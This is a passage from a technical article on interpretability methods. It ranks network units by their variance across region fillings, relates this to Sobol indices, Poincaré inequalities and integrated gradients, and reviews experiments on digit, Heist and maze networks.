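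If only 10% of surroundings switch a unit on, a test with one picture will miss it 90% of the time, and it takes 29 independently chosen pictures to bring that chance below 5%. The opposite mistake is also possible, since this unit would look like a reliable detector of the second and fourth fillings if it were tested only with the second surroundings.

Estimating the separate terms needs no extra runs, because the procedure described earlier already keeps a running mean for each column of the table, which is the average activation for one filling. The variance of these column means is roughly *V*ᵣ, and subtracting it from the region variance gives roughly *V*ᵣₛ. If the *n* surroundings are a sample from a larger set, the variance of the column means still includes about 1/*n* of the interaction. Multiplying the difference by *n*/(*n* − 1) corrects the estimate of *V*ᵣₛ, and subtracting this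 corrected estimate from the region variance gives an estimate of *V*ᵣ. With 50 surroundings, the correction raises the interaction estimate by only 2%. The two terms can't be separated with only one surrounding, because each column mean is then a single activation.

### How much interaction do networks have?

Hoyt and Owen measured how much individual pixels interact in a small network that classified handwritten digits with 98.5% accuracy. They calculated the network's *mean dimension*, which is the average number of pixels in each term of the decomposition, weighted by the term's share of the variance. A network that only added up the separate effects of its 784 pixels would have a mean dimension of 1.

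The ten values that go into the network's last step had mean dimensions between 1.35 and 1.92 across 13 ways of sampling the pixels, so most of the variance came from terms involving very few pixels. Interactions between pixels could still account for up to 35% of the variance at a mean dimension of 1.35, and up to 92% at 1.92.

The last step, softmax, turns these values into probabilities by exponentiating them, which turns sums into products. When Hoyt and Owen drew pixel values from images of one digit at a time, the mean dimensions rose to between 2.8 and 36 after softmax. The same network can therefore look nearly additive or strongly interactive, depending on whether one measures it before or after softmax.

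In *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025) found a case where the interaction was the largest term. They took 100 photographs of a car emblem at different angles and light levels and ran them through a classifier that BMW uses to check its emblems. Brightness alone accounted for 22.9% of the variance in the classifier's output, rotation alone for 36.8%, and their interaction for 40.3%. Brightness and rotation changed the whole picture, so these numbers don't apply to regions, but they show that a production network's response to one change can depend heavily on another.

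### Sobol indices for single units

Most work on Sobol indices in vision networks concerns the final output, including maps of the image regions that matter for a label. Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, instead calculated the indices for individual activations inside three classifiers, covering about 206,000 activations in AlexNet, 1.5 million in VGG11 and 553,000 in ResNet18.

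Kharyuk and colleagues applied several changes to each photograph at once. One set blacked out a rectangle, sharpened the image, shifted its pixels, removed its colour and blurred it. The other set altered brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, flipped and rotated the image, and blurred an ellipse near its centre. The order of the changes, the photograph's class, and whether the photograph came from the training or validation data were also inputs. The researchers drew all these inputs independently, using about 2.4 to 2.9 million samples per set of changes for AlexNet and ResNet18 and 590,000 to 720,000 for VGG11.

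The black rectangle and the blurred ellipse are closest to the region method, but their sizes and positions were random, and the rectangle had only one filling. The study therefore measured sensitivity to damage somewhere in the picture rather than to the content of one fixed region.

Kharyuk and colleagues found no connection between the units most sensitive to a particular change and the units with the highest overall variance, which supports splitting the variance before ranking units. In VGG11, for instance, one channel near the end of the convolutional layers was very sensitive to erasing, but its activations were not unusually variable for their size.

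The order of the changes was a real example of the *r* × *s* case. Its first-order indices were low throughout the networks but its total indices were high, so it mattered almost entirely through interactions with the changes. This makes sense, because rotating a picture and then blacking out an upright rectangle gives a different image from blacking out the rectangle first.

Total indices were also less specific. For some units, the blurred ellipse barely showed up in the first-order index but showed up clearly in the total index. But the same elliptical pattern also appeared in the total indices of all the other changes in the set, because an interaction counts towards the total index of every input involved in it.

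Kharyuk and colleagues tested the indices by using them to choose which activations to weaken, remove or amplify, then measuring the networks' accuracy on original and altered photographs. If the index for blur is accurate, changing the activations chosen with it should have its most distinctive effect on blurred photographs. First-order indices often passed this test, most clearly for blur, erasing, hue and the removal of colour, but total indices mostly failed. Region variance is the numerator of a total index, so it probably has the same weakness. This is a good reason to report *V*ᵣ beside it.

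In deeper layers, the class of the photograph explained more of the variance, and the changes to the image generally explained less. Some deep units were still sensitive to simple changes such as the loss of colour. In AlexNet's final layer, the outputs with the highest first-order indices for erasing were "screen", "television" and "monitor", probably because a black rectangle looks like a switched-off screen. Erasing alone explained only 6% of the variance even for "screen", but when the researchers amplified the activations most sensitive to erasing, AlexNet's predictions shifted towards these classes. The units apparently responded to the rectangle as an object, as well as to the loss of whatever it covered.

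### When filling and surroundings are correlated

The analysis so far assumes that the filling and the surroundings are independent. In ordinary photographs they aren't, since cows, for example, usually stand on grass. Calculating the indices from a large collection of natural images instead of pasted ones would therefore violate this assumption.

*An approximation theoretic perspective of the Sobol' indices with dependent variables* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) uses a simple example to show what goes wrong. Take the function *r* + *s*, where each input has a variance of 1 and their correlation is *ρ*. The first-order index of each input is (1 + *ρ*)/2, and the interaction's share is −*ρ*. With a correlation of 0.8, each input alone seems to explain 90% of the variance and their interaction −80%, although the function has no interaction. The total index of each input is (1 − *ρ*)/2, or 10%, far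 below its first-order index.

The total index falls because the surroundings now nearly determine the filling, so the filling can hardly vary once they are fixed. As the correlation approaches 1, the total index approaches zero, even though changing the region would change the unit's activation as much as before.

First-order indices err in the other direction and can overstate the region's influence. For a unit that responds only to the grass, *a* = *s*. If *r* and *s* are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, the region's first-order index is 0.8², or 64%, even though the region has no effect on the unit. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that Sobol indices calculated from observed inputs don't separate causal influence from confounding.

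Pasting every filling into every picture solves this problem by making the two inputs independent. Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022), in *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, compare two ways of replacing one input when the inputs are correlated. If the replacement is drawn from the values that naturally occur with the other inputs, the total index can be zero even for an input that the function uses. If it is drawn independently of the other inputs, as in pasting, the measure is zero only when the function doesn't depend on that input.

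However, the result is no longer a share of the variance in natural images. If *r* and *s* have a correlation of −0.8, the variance of *r* + *s* in natural images is only 0.4, while the region variance from pasted images is 1, which would make the region's share 250%. Both variances need to come from the same table of pasted images, where the total variance is 2 and the share is the correct 50%.

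Statisticians have developed versions of the decomposition for correlated inputs. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) analyses one that keeps the interaction uncorrelated with the separate effects but lets those effects be correlated with each other. This version correctly splits *r* + *s* into *r* and *s* with no interaction. But at a correlation of 0.8, the total variance is 3.6, of which 1 comes from each input and 1.6 from their covariance, which belongs to neither. The theory also requires the probability density of every combination of inputs to be above some minimum. Hoyt and Owen consider a related condition unrealistic even for handwritten digits, because real images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values.

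Shapley effects, another option, divide shared variance among the inputs so that the shares always add up to the total. As *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) explains, the shares combine the effects of dependence and interaction, so you can't tell from a single share which of the two produced it. Shapley effects can't separate the two units in the earlier example either. With independent inputs, each input receives half of any two-way interaction, so the region's share is 1/2 for both *r* + *s* and *r* × *s*.

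Making pasted images look realistic can also bring back the correlation between the filling and its surroundings. If an image-editing model adjusts a cow's lighting to suit each scene, the filling changes with the scene. The variance along a row still measures a response to the region, because everything outside the region stays fixed. But the variance down a column now includes changes inside the region, which makes the surroundings variance wrong, along with any ratio or index that uses it. Pasting identical pixels avoids this, though some pictures will look odd.

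## What has it found in trained networks?

Apart from Gagvani and colleagues' driving network, most of the evidence comes from small networks that read handwritten digits or play simple games. Only one of five such experiments ranked units by their variance across fillings. In the others, researchers compared activations two at a time or picked channels by eye.

| Network | What the researchers changed | How they scored or picked units |
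|---|---|---|
| Adds two digits | One of the digits | Distance between activations, for the whole network |
| Chooses between two digits | One of the digits | Correlation between activations, for each half of the network |
| Plays Heist, a game with keys and locks | The object in one place | Variance between objects, for each channel |
| Looks for cheese in a maze | The position of the cheese | Inspection by eye |
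| The same maze network | The position of one wall | Difference between two mazes, for each channel |

### Adding two digits

A network that adds two handwritten digits shown side by side in an image could handle each digit's region separately. Some units would recognise the left digit, others the right, and only the last step would combine the two. Replacing the right digit would then leave the activations of the left digit's units unchanged.

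To test how close networks come to this, one researcher joined pairs of digit images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and trained networks to predict the digits' sum, *x* + *y*. The layer before the output had only two units, enough for one number per digit. Other networks learned a changing task, *ax* + *by*, where *a* and *b* were random non-zero whole numbers from −8 to 8 that changed after every 10 passes through the training images. For the last 10 of the 100 passes, *a* and *b* were both 1, so these networks also finished by learning the plain sum.

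The changing task might lead the network to keep *x* and *y* in separate units, because it can then adapt to new weights by adjusting its last step. A network that mixes the digits early has more to relearn.

To measure the separation, the researcher kept one half of the image fixed, drew the other half at random from MNIST, and recorded the activations each time. If *v* and *w* are the lists of activations for two such images, the score is

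|*v* − *w*| / √(|*v*| |*w*|)

where |*v*| is the square root of the sum of the squared activations. The score is zero if nothing changes. It averaged about 0.68 for the fixed task and 0.55 for the changing task, or roughly 20% less, with about four training runs of each kind. If *v* and *w* are equally long, these scores correspond to angles of about 40 and 32 degrees between them.

The researcher thought the difference was real but was unhappy with the measure and couldn't say whether 20% was a lot. The figure is hard to judge because even a perfectly separated network would score above zero. Its units for the replaced digit would still change, by an amount that depends on how differently the network represents, say, a 3 and an 8.

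The score also adds up the changes in all the units, so a few strongly affected units can give the same score as many weakly affected ones. For example, one unit that changes by 2 contributes as much to the squared distance as four units that change by 1 each. Ranking the units by region variance would distinguish these cases without extra data. The average squared distance between two random fillings is exactly twice the sum of the units' region variances, so the researcher could have kept the terms of this sum separate. In a well-separated network, the units that vary with the left digit would be different from those that vary with the right.

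### Two modules that exchange information

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) built the separation into the network and tested whether it survived training. The network has two modules of 25 neurons each. Neurons are densely connected within each module, but only a fraction *p* of the possible connections between the modules exist. Each module receives an image of one digit. The network has to output one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit if not. A module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit saying whether that digit is odd or even.

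If the modules aren't connected, replacing the second digit can't affect the first module, just as changing a region outside a unit's receptive field can't affect the unit. Even one connection may let the change affect many of the first module's neurons, because the signal can spread through the module over the next few time steps. So finding that a neuron responds to the other digit means little unless we know how strongly it responds.

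Béna and Goodman describe the wiring with a standard score, *Q*. This is the share of all connections that lie within modules, minus the share that random wiring would give. If a module has *n* neurons, it has *n*² internal connections and sends *pn*² connections to the other module, so the share within modules is 1/(1 + *p*). Random wiring would put half the connections within modules. Therefore

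*Q* = 1/(1 + *p*) − 1/2 = (1 − *p*) / (2(1 + *p*))

*Q* is 0 when the modules are as densely connected to each other as they are internally, and it approaches 0.5 as the connections between them disappear.

To find out what the modules respond to, Béna and Goodman varied one digit and held the other fixed. For two inputs *x* and *x′* that share digit *k*, they correlated the module's activations for *x* with its activations for *x′*. Averaged over many such pairs, this gives

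*M*(*m*, *k*) = E[corr(*h*ₘ(*x*), *h*ₘ(*x′*)) | *x* and *x′* share digit *k*]

where *h*ₘ(*x*) is the list of activations in module *m*. A value near 1 means that the module's activations stay almost the same as long as digit *k* does, whatever happens to the other digit. High correlation therefore usually goes with low region variance for the other digit's half of the input.

Some correlation would remain even if both digits changed. Béna and Goodman therefore subtract a baseline *b*, the average correlation over all pairs of inputs, and divide by 1 − *b*. Suppose the baseline is 0.2, and the first module's correlation is 0.9 when its own digit stays the same and 0.25 when only the other digit stays the same. The corrected values are 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 and 0.05/0.8 = 0.0625. Their difference, about 0.81, is the module's degree of specialisation, where 1 means its activity depends only on its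 own digit. The network's score is high when its two modules specialise in different digits.

The modules specialised only weakly even when *Q* was above 0.4, and the score rose sharply only as *Q* neared its maximum. At *Q* = 0.4, 90% of the connections lie within modules, but about 69 still run in each direction between them. The task requires only one bit to cross, so the modules could exchange far more information than they needed to.

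In earlier work with modules of 100 neurons, Béna and Goodman (2021, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*) located the start of the rise more precisely. The correlation score started to increase only above *Q* = 0.49, when fewer than about 100 of the 10,000 possible connections ran between the modules in each direction. At *Q* = 0.35, where 85% of the connections lie within modules, there was little or no specialisation.

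Two other measures in the 2025 study gave similar results. Béna and Goodman trained a second network to recognise each digit from a single module's activations, and they also silenced a module and measured how much this impaired recognition of each digit. The agreement makes it less likely that the result is an artefact of correlation, although all three measures score whole modules and don't identify the neurons responsible.

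In their 2021 work, Béna and Goodman also found that reading digits from a module's activations can be misleading. When they retrained the whole step from the module to its output, it recognised digits extremely well even if the module's internal weights were random. The activations still contained much of the original image, so the retrained step could do the recognising by itself. They made the test harder by first passing the activations through a layer of only 5 neurons.

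### What made the modules specialise

In the main 2025 experiment, each module received only its own digit. A layer in an ordinary vision network is often more like another version that Béna and Goodman tested, in which both modules received both digits. These modules specialised much less. Module size mattered most in this version, and specialisation appeared when a module became too small to recognise both digits by itself. Large networks usually have spare capacity, so in layers where every unit can depend on both regions, many units probably respond to both.

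Specialisation also depended on the training data. When the two digits were often the same, the modules didn't specialise, since each digit carried a lot of information about the other. Modules that learned from two separate sets of letters specialised more. Pasting fillings independently removes the correlation from the *test* images, but the network may have learned to mix the two regions because they were correlated in training.

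The way the network made its decision also affected measured specialisation. In some versions, each module produced an answer and the network used the more confident one. One module then often made all the decisions and so had to recognise both digits, while the other supplied context. The modules had different roles but scored low on specialisation because the measures compare only how closely each module follows each digit.

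Specialisation also changed while the network processed a single input. With many connections between the modules, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate and then stayed about the same. When the images had noise that changed at each step, specialisation kept falling, probably because each step brought new information worth exchanging. In another test, the digits appeared at different times. When only one digit was visible, the module for the other digit also began to specialise in the visible one.

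In networks with internal feedback like these, a ranking of units therefore depends on when the researcher records the activations. A neuron may show no response to the other digit before the modules communicate and a strong response two steps later.

These networks are tiny, and the task in each experiment has an obvious division into two parts. Larger networks or other training methods could behave differently. But the task seems close to ideal for producing separate modules, and the modules still mostly mixed the digits.

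### Swapping objects in Heist

The closest match to the region method is an experiment on Heist, a computer game in which an agent collects keys and opens locks to reach a gem. The agent needs up to three keys, in the order blue, green, red. Researchers trained a convolutional network on an unlimited supply of generated levels for about 800 million steps of play, until it had mastered the game. They gave it 5 convolutional layers instead of the usual 15 to leave less to analyse.

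They then built a T-shaped maze with the agent at the base and one object at the end of an arm. The agent followed a single path, and at every step they ran four versions of the picture through the network. The versions differed only in whether the object was the blue key, the green key, the red key or the gem.

The researchers compared four objects in the same maze while the agent moved through it. For each channel, they averaged the activations over all positions in the grid, which gave four curves over time, one for each object. They then examined the channels whose averages had the highest variance between objects.

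In two of the later convolutional layers, conv3a and conv4a, the researchers found that the same channels responded to all four objects, at different levels, rather than a separate channel responding to each. A channel's average activation might be low for one key, higher for another and higher still for the gem, but the four curves rose and fell together as the agent walked. The correlation between the curves averaged 0.956 in conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a.

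The gaps between the curves are better evidence of a response to the object than the correlations are. A constant gap doesn't affect correlation. For example, the curves 1, 2, 4 and 6, 7, 9 have a correlation of 1, although the second is always 5 higher. The correlation would also be close to 1 for a channel that follows the agent's position and hardly responds to the object, because the agent's path was the same for all four curves. The high correlations do show that the object mostly shifted these curves up or down without changing their shape.

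Averaging over positions does little harm here, since the object stayed in one place. Using a single maze is a bigger concern, because a different arrangement of walls might widen, eliminate or reverse a gap between two objects.

### Shifting every activation

If the activation level determined which object the agent went for, raising or lowering it should change the agent's choice. The researchers tested this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. Normally, the agent took the blue key first 93% of the time, even though it could have gone straight to the gem.

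They then added the same number to every activation in a layer. Adding 4.8 throughout conv4a made the agent go for the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key 52% of the time. The agent could still find its way through the maze, but when the shifts were very large it more often failed to collect anything. The researchers had tried several changes that were more targeted, and these controlled the agent's choice much less precisely.

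This is a surprisingly large effect for such a crude change, but it only partly supports the idea that the level encodes the object. If the four objects lay along one scale, increasing shifts in one direction should select them in order. In conv4a, green needed a positive shift and red a negative one. But in conv2a, an earlier layer, the agent chose the red key 75% of the time after a positive shift of just 0.3, and the gem 12.2% of the time after a shift of 0.4. The gem was easiest to select in the first layer, conv1a, where the best shift worked 50% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that it's hard to predict which shift will lead to which object.

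### Marking places still to visit

The researchers found a better explanation by looking at whole games. They plotted the top six channels, ranked by variance over time rather than between objects, and found that the average activations jumped whenever the agent collected something. In the full grids of activations, strongly negative values followed the corridors and marked the areas where the agent still had to go. After the agent collected an object, the values around it rose to nearly zero, which raised the average. In channel 18 of conv4a, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of one game to −0.8 near the end.

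This can explain why adding a positive number leads to the green key, since the activations then resemble those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. It doesn't explain why adding a negative number leads to the red key, and the researchers say they aren't sure.

It also makes the averages harder to interpret. If a channel like 18 also varies between objects, its average depends on the object and on how much of the game remains, so an average of −6 could arise in several ways. The variance ratio would penalise such a channel if the surroundings included early and late stages of the game. The T-shaped maze had only one object to collect, so it couldn't reveal this.

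To test the explanation, the researchers set the activations to zero in three of the four arms of the cross. They left the walls unchanged, so the agent could still walk anywhere, but in their tests it always went to the remaining arm. When they shuffled the objects among the arms, the agent still avoided the arms with zeroed activations. They then removed channels from the intervention one by one and found that 13 of the 32 were enough to produce the effect every time. Leaving out a single important channel reduced the success rate by up to 25%.

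These results are good evidence that the network uses the activations to determine where to go, but weaker evidence that it uses them to identify the object, since the effect didn't depend on which object was there. Zero is within the normal range of these activations, so the test is more convincing than one that pushes them to extreme values.

### Looking for hidden object detectors

A channel that responds to several objects might be mixing a separate signal for each one. The researchers looked for these signals with sparse autoencoders, networks that convert a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero for any given input. They trained five autoencoders for each of conv3a and conv4a, with four times as many latents as the layer had channels. When they replaced the original activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions, the agent performed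 about as well as before (99.6% of its original performance for conv4a and 102% for conv3a), so the autoencoders had kept nearly everything that mattered for the game.

The latents didn't separate the objects either. The researchers placed all four objects in different arms of a maze and set one latent at one location to a range of values. A single latent could attract the agent towards several objects, depending on the value, and the original channels behaved the same way. The researchers concluded that the sharing was a real property of the network, not a result of representing too many signals with too few channels.

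That conclusion is plausible but not very secure. Most of the successful changes needed values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so they show how the later layers respond to extreme inputs, which may differ from what happens in an ordinary game. A different autoencoder might also have found a cleaner separation.

In the first layer, by contrast, five channels could each detect a blue key with more than 90% accuracy, five others could detect a red key, and three could detect the gem. The sharing therefore seems to begin after the network has detected the objects separately. A researcher who ranked only the first layer might have reported the opposite result.

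The researchers also trained linear classifiers on each layer to predict which object the agent had to collect next. Accuracy was 20.0% in the first layer, 96.6% in conv2a and 99.3% in conv3a, then fell to 76.8% in the second fully connected layer. The first-layer result is odd, because a classifier using the whole layer should do at least as well as one channel. Detecting a blue key is easier than working out whether it is the next target, which may explain part of the difference. Accuracy at predicting the direction in which the agent had to move rose somewhat in later layers, reaching 67.3% in the second fully connected layer.

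All these results come from one game and one small network, and most come from a single point in its training. The pattern of negative activations appeared at other points too, but the roles of individual channels changed, so channel 18 may do something else after more training.

### Moving the cheese

The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied seems to have more specialised channels. It has 15 convolutional layers and learned in mazes where the cheese was always within the top-right 5 by 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

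Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They could predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the point of choice to the cheese in a straight line, and from the point of choice to the cheese along the corridors. The straight-line distance mattered even after they accounted for the walking distance, which suggests that cheese has more influence when it is close by in the image. The effect of the cheese therefore depends heavily on the surroundings, as it does for the gated units described earlier.

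The researchers selected the 11 cheese-tracking channels by eye, without calculating variance or setting a threshold. They then tested the channels by activation resampling at the point of choice in 200 mazes. Replacing the channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the most likely move in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes.

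The 40% is more impressive than it may sound, because the same move is often right for two different cheese positions. Because the cheese was in the same position, the 11% suggests that the channels also carry some information about the rest of the maze. So a unit can follow the region closely and still depend somewhat on the surroundings.

Mini and colleagues also manually set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5 at a chosen location. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It was harder to steer to places far from its usual route to the top-right corner.

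They measured the effect by taking the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to a target, then averaging over all the squares a target could occupy. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, changing channel 55 alone gave 0.647, and changing all 11 channels gave 0.695. Because the probabilities multiply along a path, this difference roughly doubles the chance of going directly to a target ten moves away, from about 1.3% (0.647¹⁰) to about 2.6% (0.695¹⁰).

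Putting real cheese at the target worked better still, so Mini and colleagues concluded that the network also follows the cheese through mechanisms other than the 11 channels. Some of these might be in the same layer, in channels whose response is too faint or scattered to notice by eye. Ranking the layer's channels by variance at each position would be a natural way to look for them. Others could be in different layers, which this ranking would miss.

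The Heist researchers suggest roughly that a network with one goal develops dedicated channels, while a network with several goals shares them. But the two networks also differ in depth and training, and their researchers selected channels in different ways. More importantly, cheese was the only object the maze agent had to find, so a channel that follows it might respond just as well to a key or a gem. Researchers could test this by replacing the cheese with other objects in the same square, which moving the cheese can't do.

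### Moving one wall

Another researcher studied why the same maze network sometimes goes to the corner. They made two mazes that differed only in the position of one wall. The agent had to go up to reach the cheese in the first maze and right in the second. The researcher then looked for channels in the last convolutional layer whose activations differed greatly between the mazes.

Channel 121 stood out for its higher activations when the path to the cheese led up. This was the case in two of the eight pictures made by rotating the two mazes. The channel's activations summed to 36.7 and 35.3 in these two pictures, and to between 1.4 and 10.4 in the other six. A sum is enough here because the channel's high values appeared only around the agent, so their position added little information.

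The selection used the difference between two fillings, which amounts to a region variance with *m* = 2 and very few surroundings. The researcher also outlined a systematic version, which compares each activation's difference between the two mazes with its standard deviation over many random mazes. Apart from the square, this is close to the variance ratio, but the random mazes would vary everything, not only the surroundings.

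Channel 121 tracks the direction in which the agent should go, rather than the wall itself. It responds to the wall because moving the wall changes the route. The region method can find a unit like this, but the size of the response isn't enough to determine whether the unit represents the region's content or something that follows from it.

The researcher then tested the channel on thousands of random mazes. When the cheese was in the top-right area, as in training, a sum above 30 meant that the path to the cheese almost certainly led up. When the cheese could be elsewhere, this no longer held. If the sum was above 30 and the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it still went up in about 95% of mazes, but it usually didn't find the cheese.

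Channel 73 does the same for moves to the right. In training-like mazes with a high sum, the cheese lay to the right and the agent went right in 98% of cases. In the other mazes, the agent also went right in 98% of cases, but the cheese was to the right in only 33% and the corner in 65%. "The cheese is to the right" and "the agent is about to go right" describe the channel equally well in the first set of mazes, but only the second description works in both sets.

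To check whether channel 121 affects the agent's moves, the researcher set it to zero in 1,000 smaller mazes. The cheese was in the bottom-right corner, so the agent rarely needed to go up. The agent then found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, up from 40%. The change helped in 15.7% of the mazes and hurt in 3.5%, so the channel pushes the agent upwards, and in these mazes the push hurts more often than it helps.

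Zeroing 16 channels that differed strongly between the original two mazes changed the agent's moves a lot, but the agent would still have gone to the cheese rather than the top-right corner. The researcher concluded only that the information is spread over many channels. Zeroing is also a poor test for some of these channels. Of the ten that differed most, channel 121 is often close to zero in normal play, but channel 7 ranges from about 20 to 55, so zeroing it gives the next layer a value it would never normally receive.

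## How does it compare with gradient-based attribution?

Gradient-based attribution usually scores the pixels for a chosen unit, while the region method scores the units for a chosen set of pixels. The two are closely related. The derivatives for one image can be arranged in a table with a row for every unit and a column for every pixel, where each entry is the rate at which the unit's activation changes as the pixel gets brighter. One row, arranged in the shape of the image, is a *saliency map*, the usual product of gradient-based attribution. A researcher can find the units that respond to a region by looking for rows with large entries in the region's columns.

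Gradients can rank units as well as pixels, but this takes more computation than the region method. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm, computes the derivatives of one unit at a time. According to *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014), computing all the derivatives of one output this way takes at most 4 to 6 times as much computation as the output itself, however many inputs there are. This is efficient for a single unit, but the maze layer that Mini and colleagues studied has 32,768 units, so covering them all would take 32,768 backward passes per image. The region method needs only 200 forward passes to test 4 fillings of the region in each of 50 mazes.

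In a single pass, forward-mode differentiation computes how fast every unit in the network changes in response to one particular change to the pixels. A different change requires another pass.

### Predicting the variance from the gradient

For small changes, the gradient predicts the region variance. Fix the surroundings *s*, write each filling *r* as a list of pixel values, and let *r̄* be the average filling. Close to *r̄*, a unit's activation is roughly linear:

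*a(r, s)* ≈ *a(r̄, s)* + *g*ᵀ(*r* − *r̄*)

Here *g* is the unit's gradient over the region's pixels, and *g*ᵀ(*r* − *r̄*) multiplies each pixel's change by its derivative and adds up the results. Since *a(r̄, s)* is the same for every filling, all the variance comes from the second term:

Varᵣ *a(r, s)* ≈ *g*ᵀΣ*g*

Σ is the covariance matrix of the fillings. It holds the variance of each pixel and the covariance of each pair of pixels. Averaging *g*ᵀΣ*g* over several surroundings estimates the region variance.

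The formula accounts for how pixels vary together across the fillings, which a saliency map leaves out. Suppose the region has two pixels, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation across the fillings is 0.9. One unit adds the two pixels, so its gradient is (1, 1), and another subtracts one from the other, so its gradient is (1, −1). The gradients have the same length, so ranking by length would tie the units. But the region variance is 1 + 1 + 1.8 = 3.8 for the unit that adds and 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2 for the unit that subtracts. The second unit is just as sensitive, but to the difference between the pixels, which varies little across the fillings.

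Ranking units by *g*ᵀΣ*g* requires a set of fillings to calculate Σ. Forward-mode differentiation can then compute *g*ᵀ(*r* − *r̄*) for every unit, with one pass per filling. Running the network on the fillings takes the same number of passes and gives the exact variance, so the approximation saves no computation.

### When the changes are large

Suppose a unit's activation is max(0, *x* − 1), where *x* is the brightness of the region. For brightnesses of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the activations are 0, 0, 1 and 2, with a sample variance of 0.92. The formula predicts a variance of 0 if the gradient is taken at *x* = 0, where it is 0, and 1.67 if it is taken at *x* = 2, where it is 1. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) mentions a similar problem at the other extreme, where gradients often vanish because a class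 score is already close to its maximum.

An obvious remedy is to measure the gradient at many fillings instead of one. This leads to a real guarantee, a *Poincaré inequality*, which limits how much a function can vary if its derivative is small on average:

region variance ≤ *C* × (mean squared derivative)

*C* is 1/π² for a single pixel whose brightness is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and it equals the pixel's variance if the brightness is normally distributed. Kucherenko and Iooss credit Sobol and Kucherenko with proving both results.

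The proof starts by fixing the surroundings and subtracting the row mean *A(s)* from the activation, so that the result averages zero over the fillings. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the derivative, so the one-pixel inequality bounds the variance along that row. Averaging this bound over the rows gives the result above. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) gives a general version of the proof.

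A region usually has many pixels, and they are correlated. For normally distributed fillings, Heredia (2026), in *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions*, gives the limit

region variance ≤ E[*g*ᵀΣ*g*]

This formula is the earlier one with the gradients averaged over all the fillings. It therefore approximates the variance when the changes are small and gives an upper limit on it when they are large.

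The guarantee holds only if the filling is independent of the surroundings, as it is when the researcher pastes every filling into every picture. The unit's activation can have corners, such as where a network replaces negative totals with zero, but it can't have jumps. The guarantee also requires the fillings to come from a continuous distribution over a connected set of images, and even then the inequality fails for some heavy-tailed distributions.

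The constant *C* depends on the fillings, not the unit, so the same value applies to the whole network. A researcher can safely drop a unit with a tiny mean squared gradient without testing it further, but a large gradient does not guarantee a large variance. For a brightness *x* between 0 and 1, the activation 3*x* has a variance of 0.75 and an upper limit of 0.91. The activation sin(20π*x*) has a variance of only 0.5 but an upper limit of 200, because it rises and falls steeply many times, so ranking the two units by gradient would put them in the wrong order.

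Kucherenko and Iooss likewise warn that rankings by gradient and by total index can differ greatly for highly non-linear functions. In one of their test functions, the most important of eight inputs has a total index of 0.788 and a limit of 3.828, which is useless as an estimate because the index can't exceed 1. The limits still rank all eight inputs correctly.

The connectedness condition matters most here. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (Roustant, Barthe and Iooss, 2016) gives a simple counterexample in which the input always lies between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, and the function is 0 on the lower interval and 1 on the upper one. Its derivative is zero wherever the input can be, yet its variance is 1/4 if the intervals are equally likely. Keys, gems and bare floor are a more extreme case because these fillings are isolated points. A unit could have a zero gradient at all three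 and still output 0 for the floor and 10 for the gem.

For the earlier unit, max(0, *x* − 1), the squared gradients at the four brightnesses are 0, 0, 1 and 1 (software usually returns 0 at the corner, *x* = 1). Multiplying their average by the variance of the brightness gives 0.83. This is much closer to the true variance of 0.92 than the 0 or 1.67 that a single gradient gives. Because it is below the true variance, the estimate isn't an upper limit.

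### Following the gradient from one filling to another

*Integrated gradients* deals with gaps between fillings by measuring gradients along the way. The method takes an image *x* and a baseline image *x̄*, blends gradually from one to the other, and averages each pixel's gradient over the blends. The pixel's score is this average times the pixel's total change:

score of pixel *i* = (*xᵢ* − *x̄ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*a*(*x̄* + *α*(*x* − *x̄*))/∂*xᵢ* d*α*

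The baseline is often a black image, but suppose it is the same maze with a different filling. Pixels outside the region don't change, so their scores are zero. The scores inside the region add up to the difference between the unit's two activations, because adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total rise. For example, as *x* goes from 0 to 3, the slope of max(0, *x* − 1) is 0 for the first third of the way and 1 for the rest. The average slope is 2/3, and 2/3 × 3 = 2, which matches the function's rise from 0 to 2.

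Region variance is half the mean squared difference between the activations for two fillings of the region. Integrated gradients scores computed from one filling to the other sum to that difference, so region variance is also exactly half the mean square of the summed scores, however large the change.

Integrated gradients is an indirect way to rank units, because running the network once on each picture gives the same difference in activation as the whole series of gradients. It does add detail inside the region. For instance, the scores could show that a unit distinguishes the gem from the key by a few bright pixels along one edge. But the scores depend on the blended pictures, and a picture that is half key and half gem is unlike anything the network saw in training. A different path between the two pictures would divide the same total differently among the pixels.

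### Do saliency maps depend on the network?

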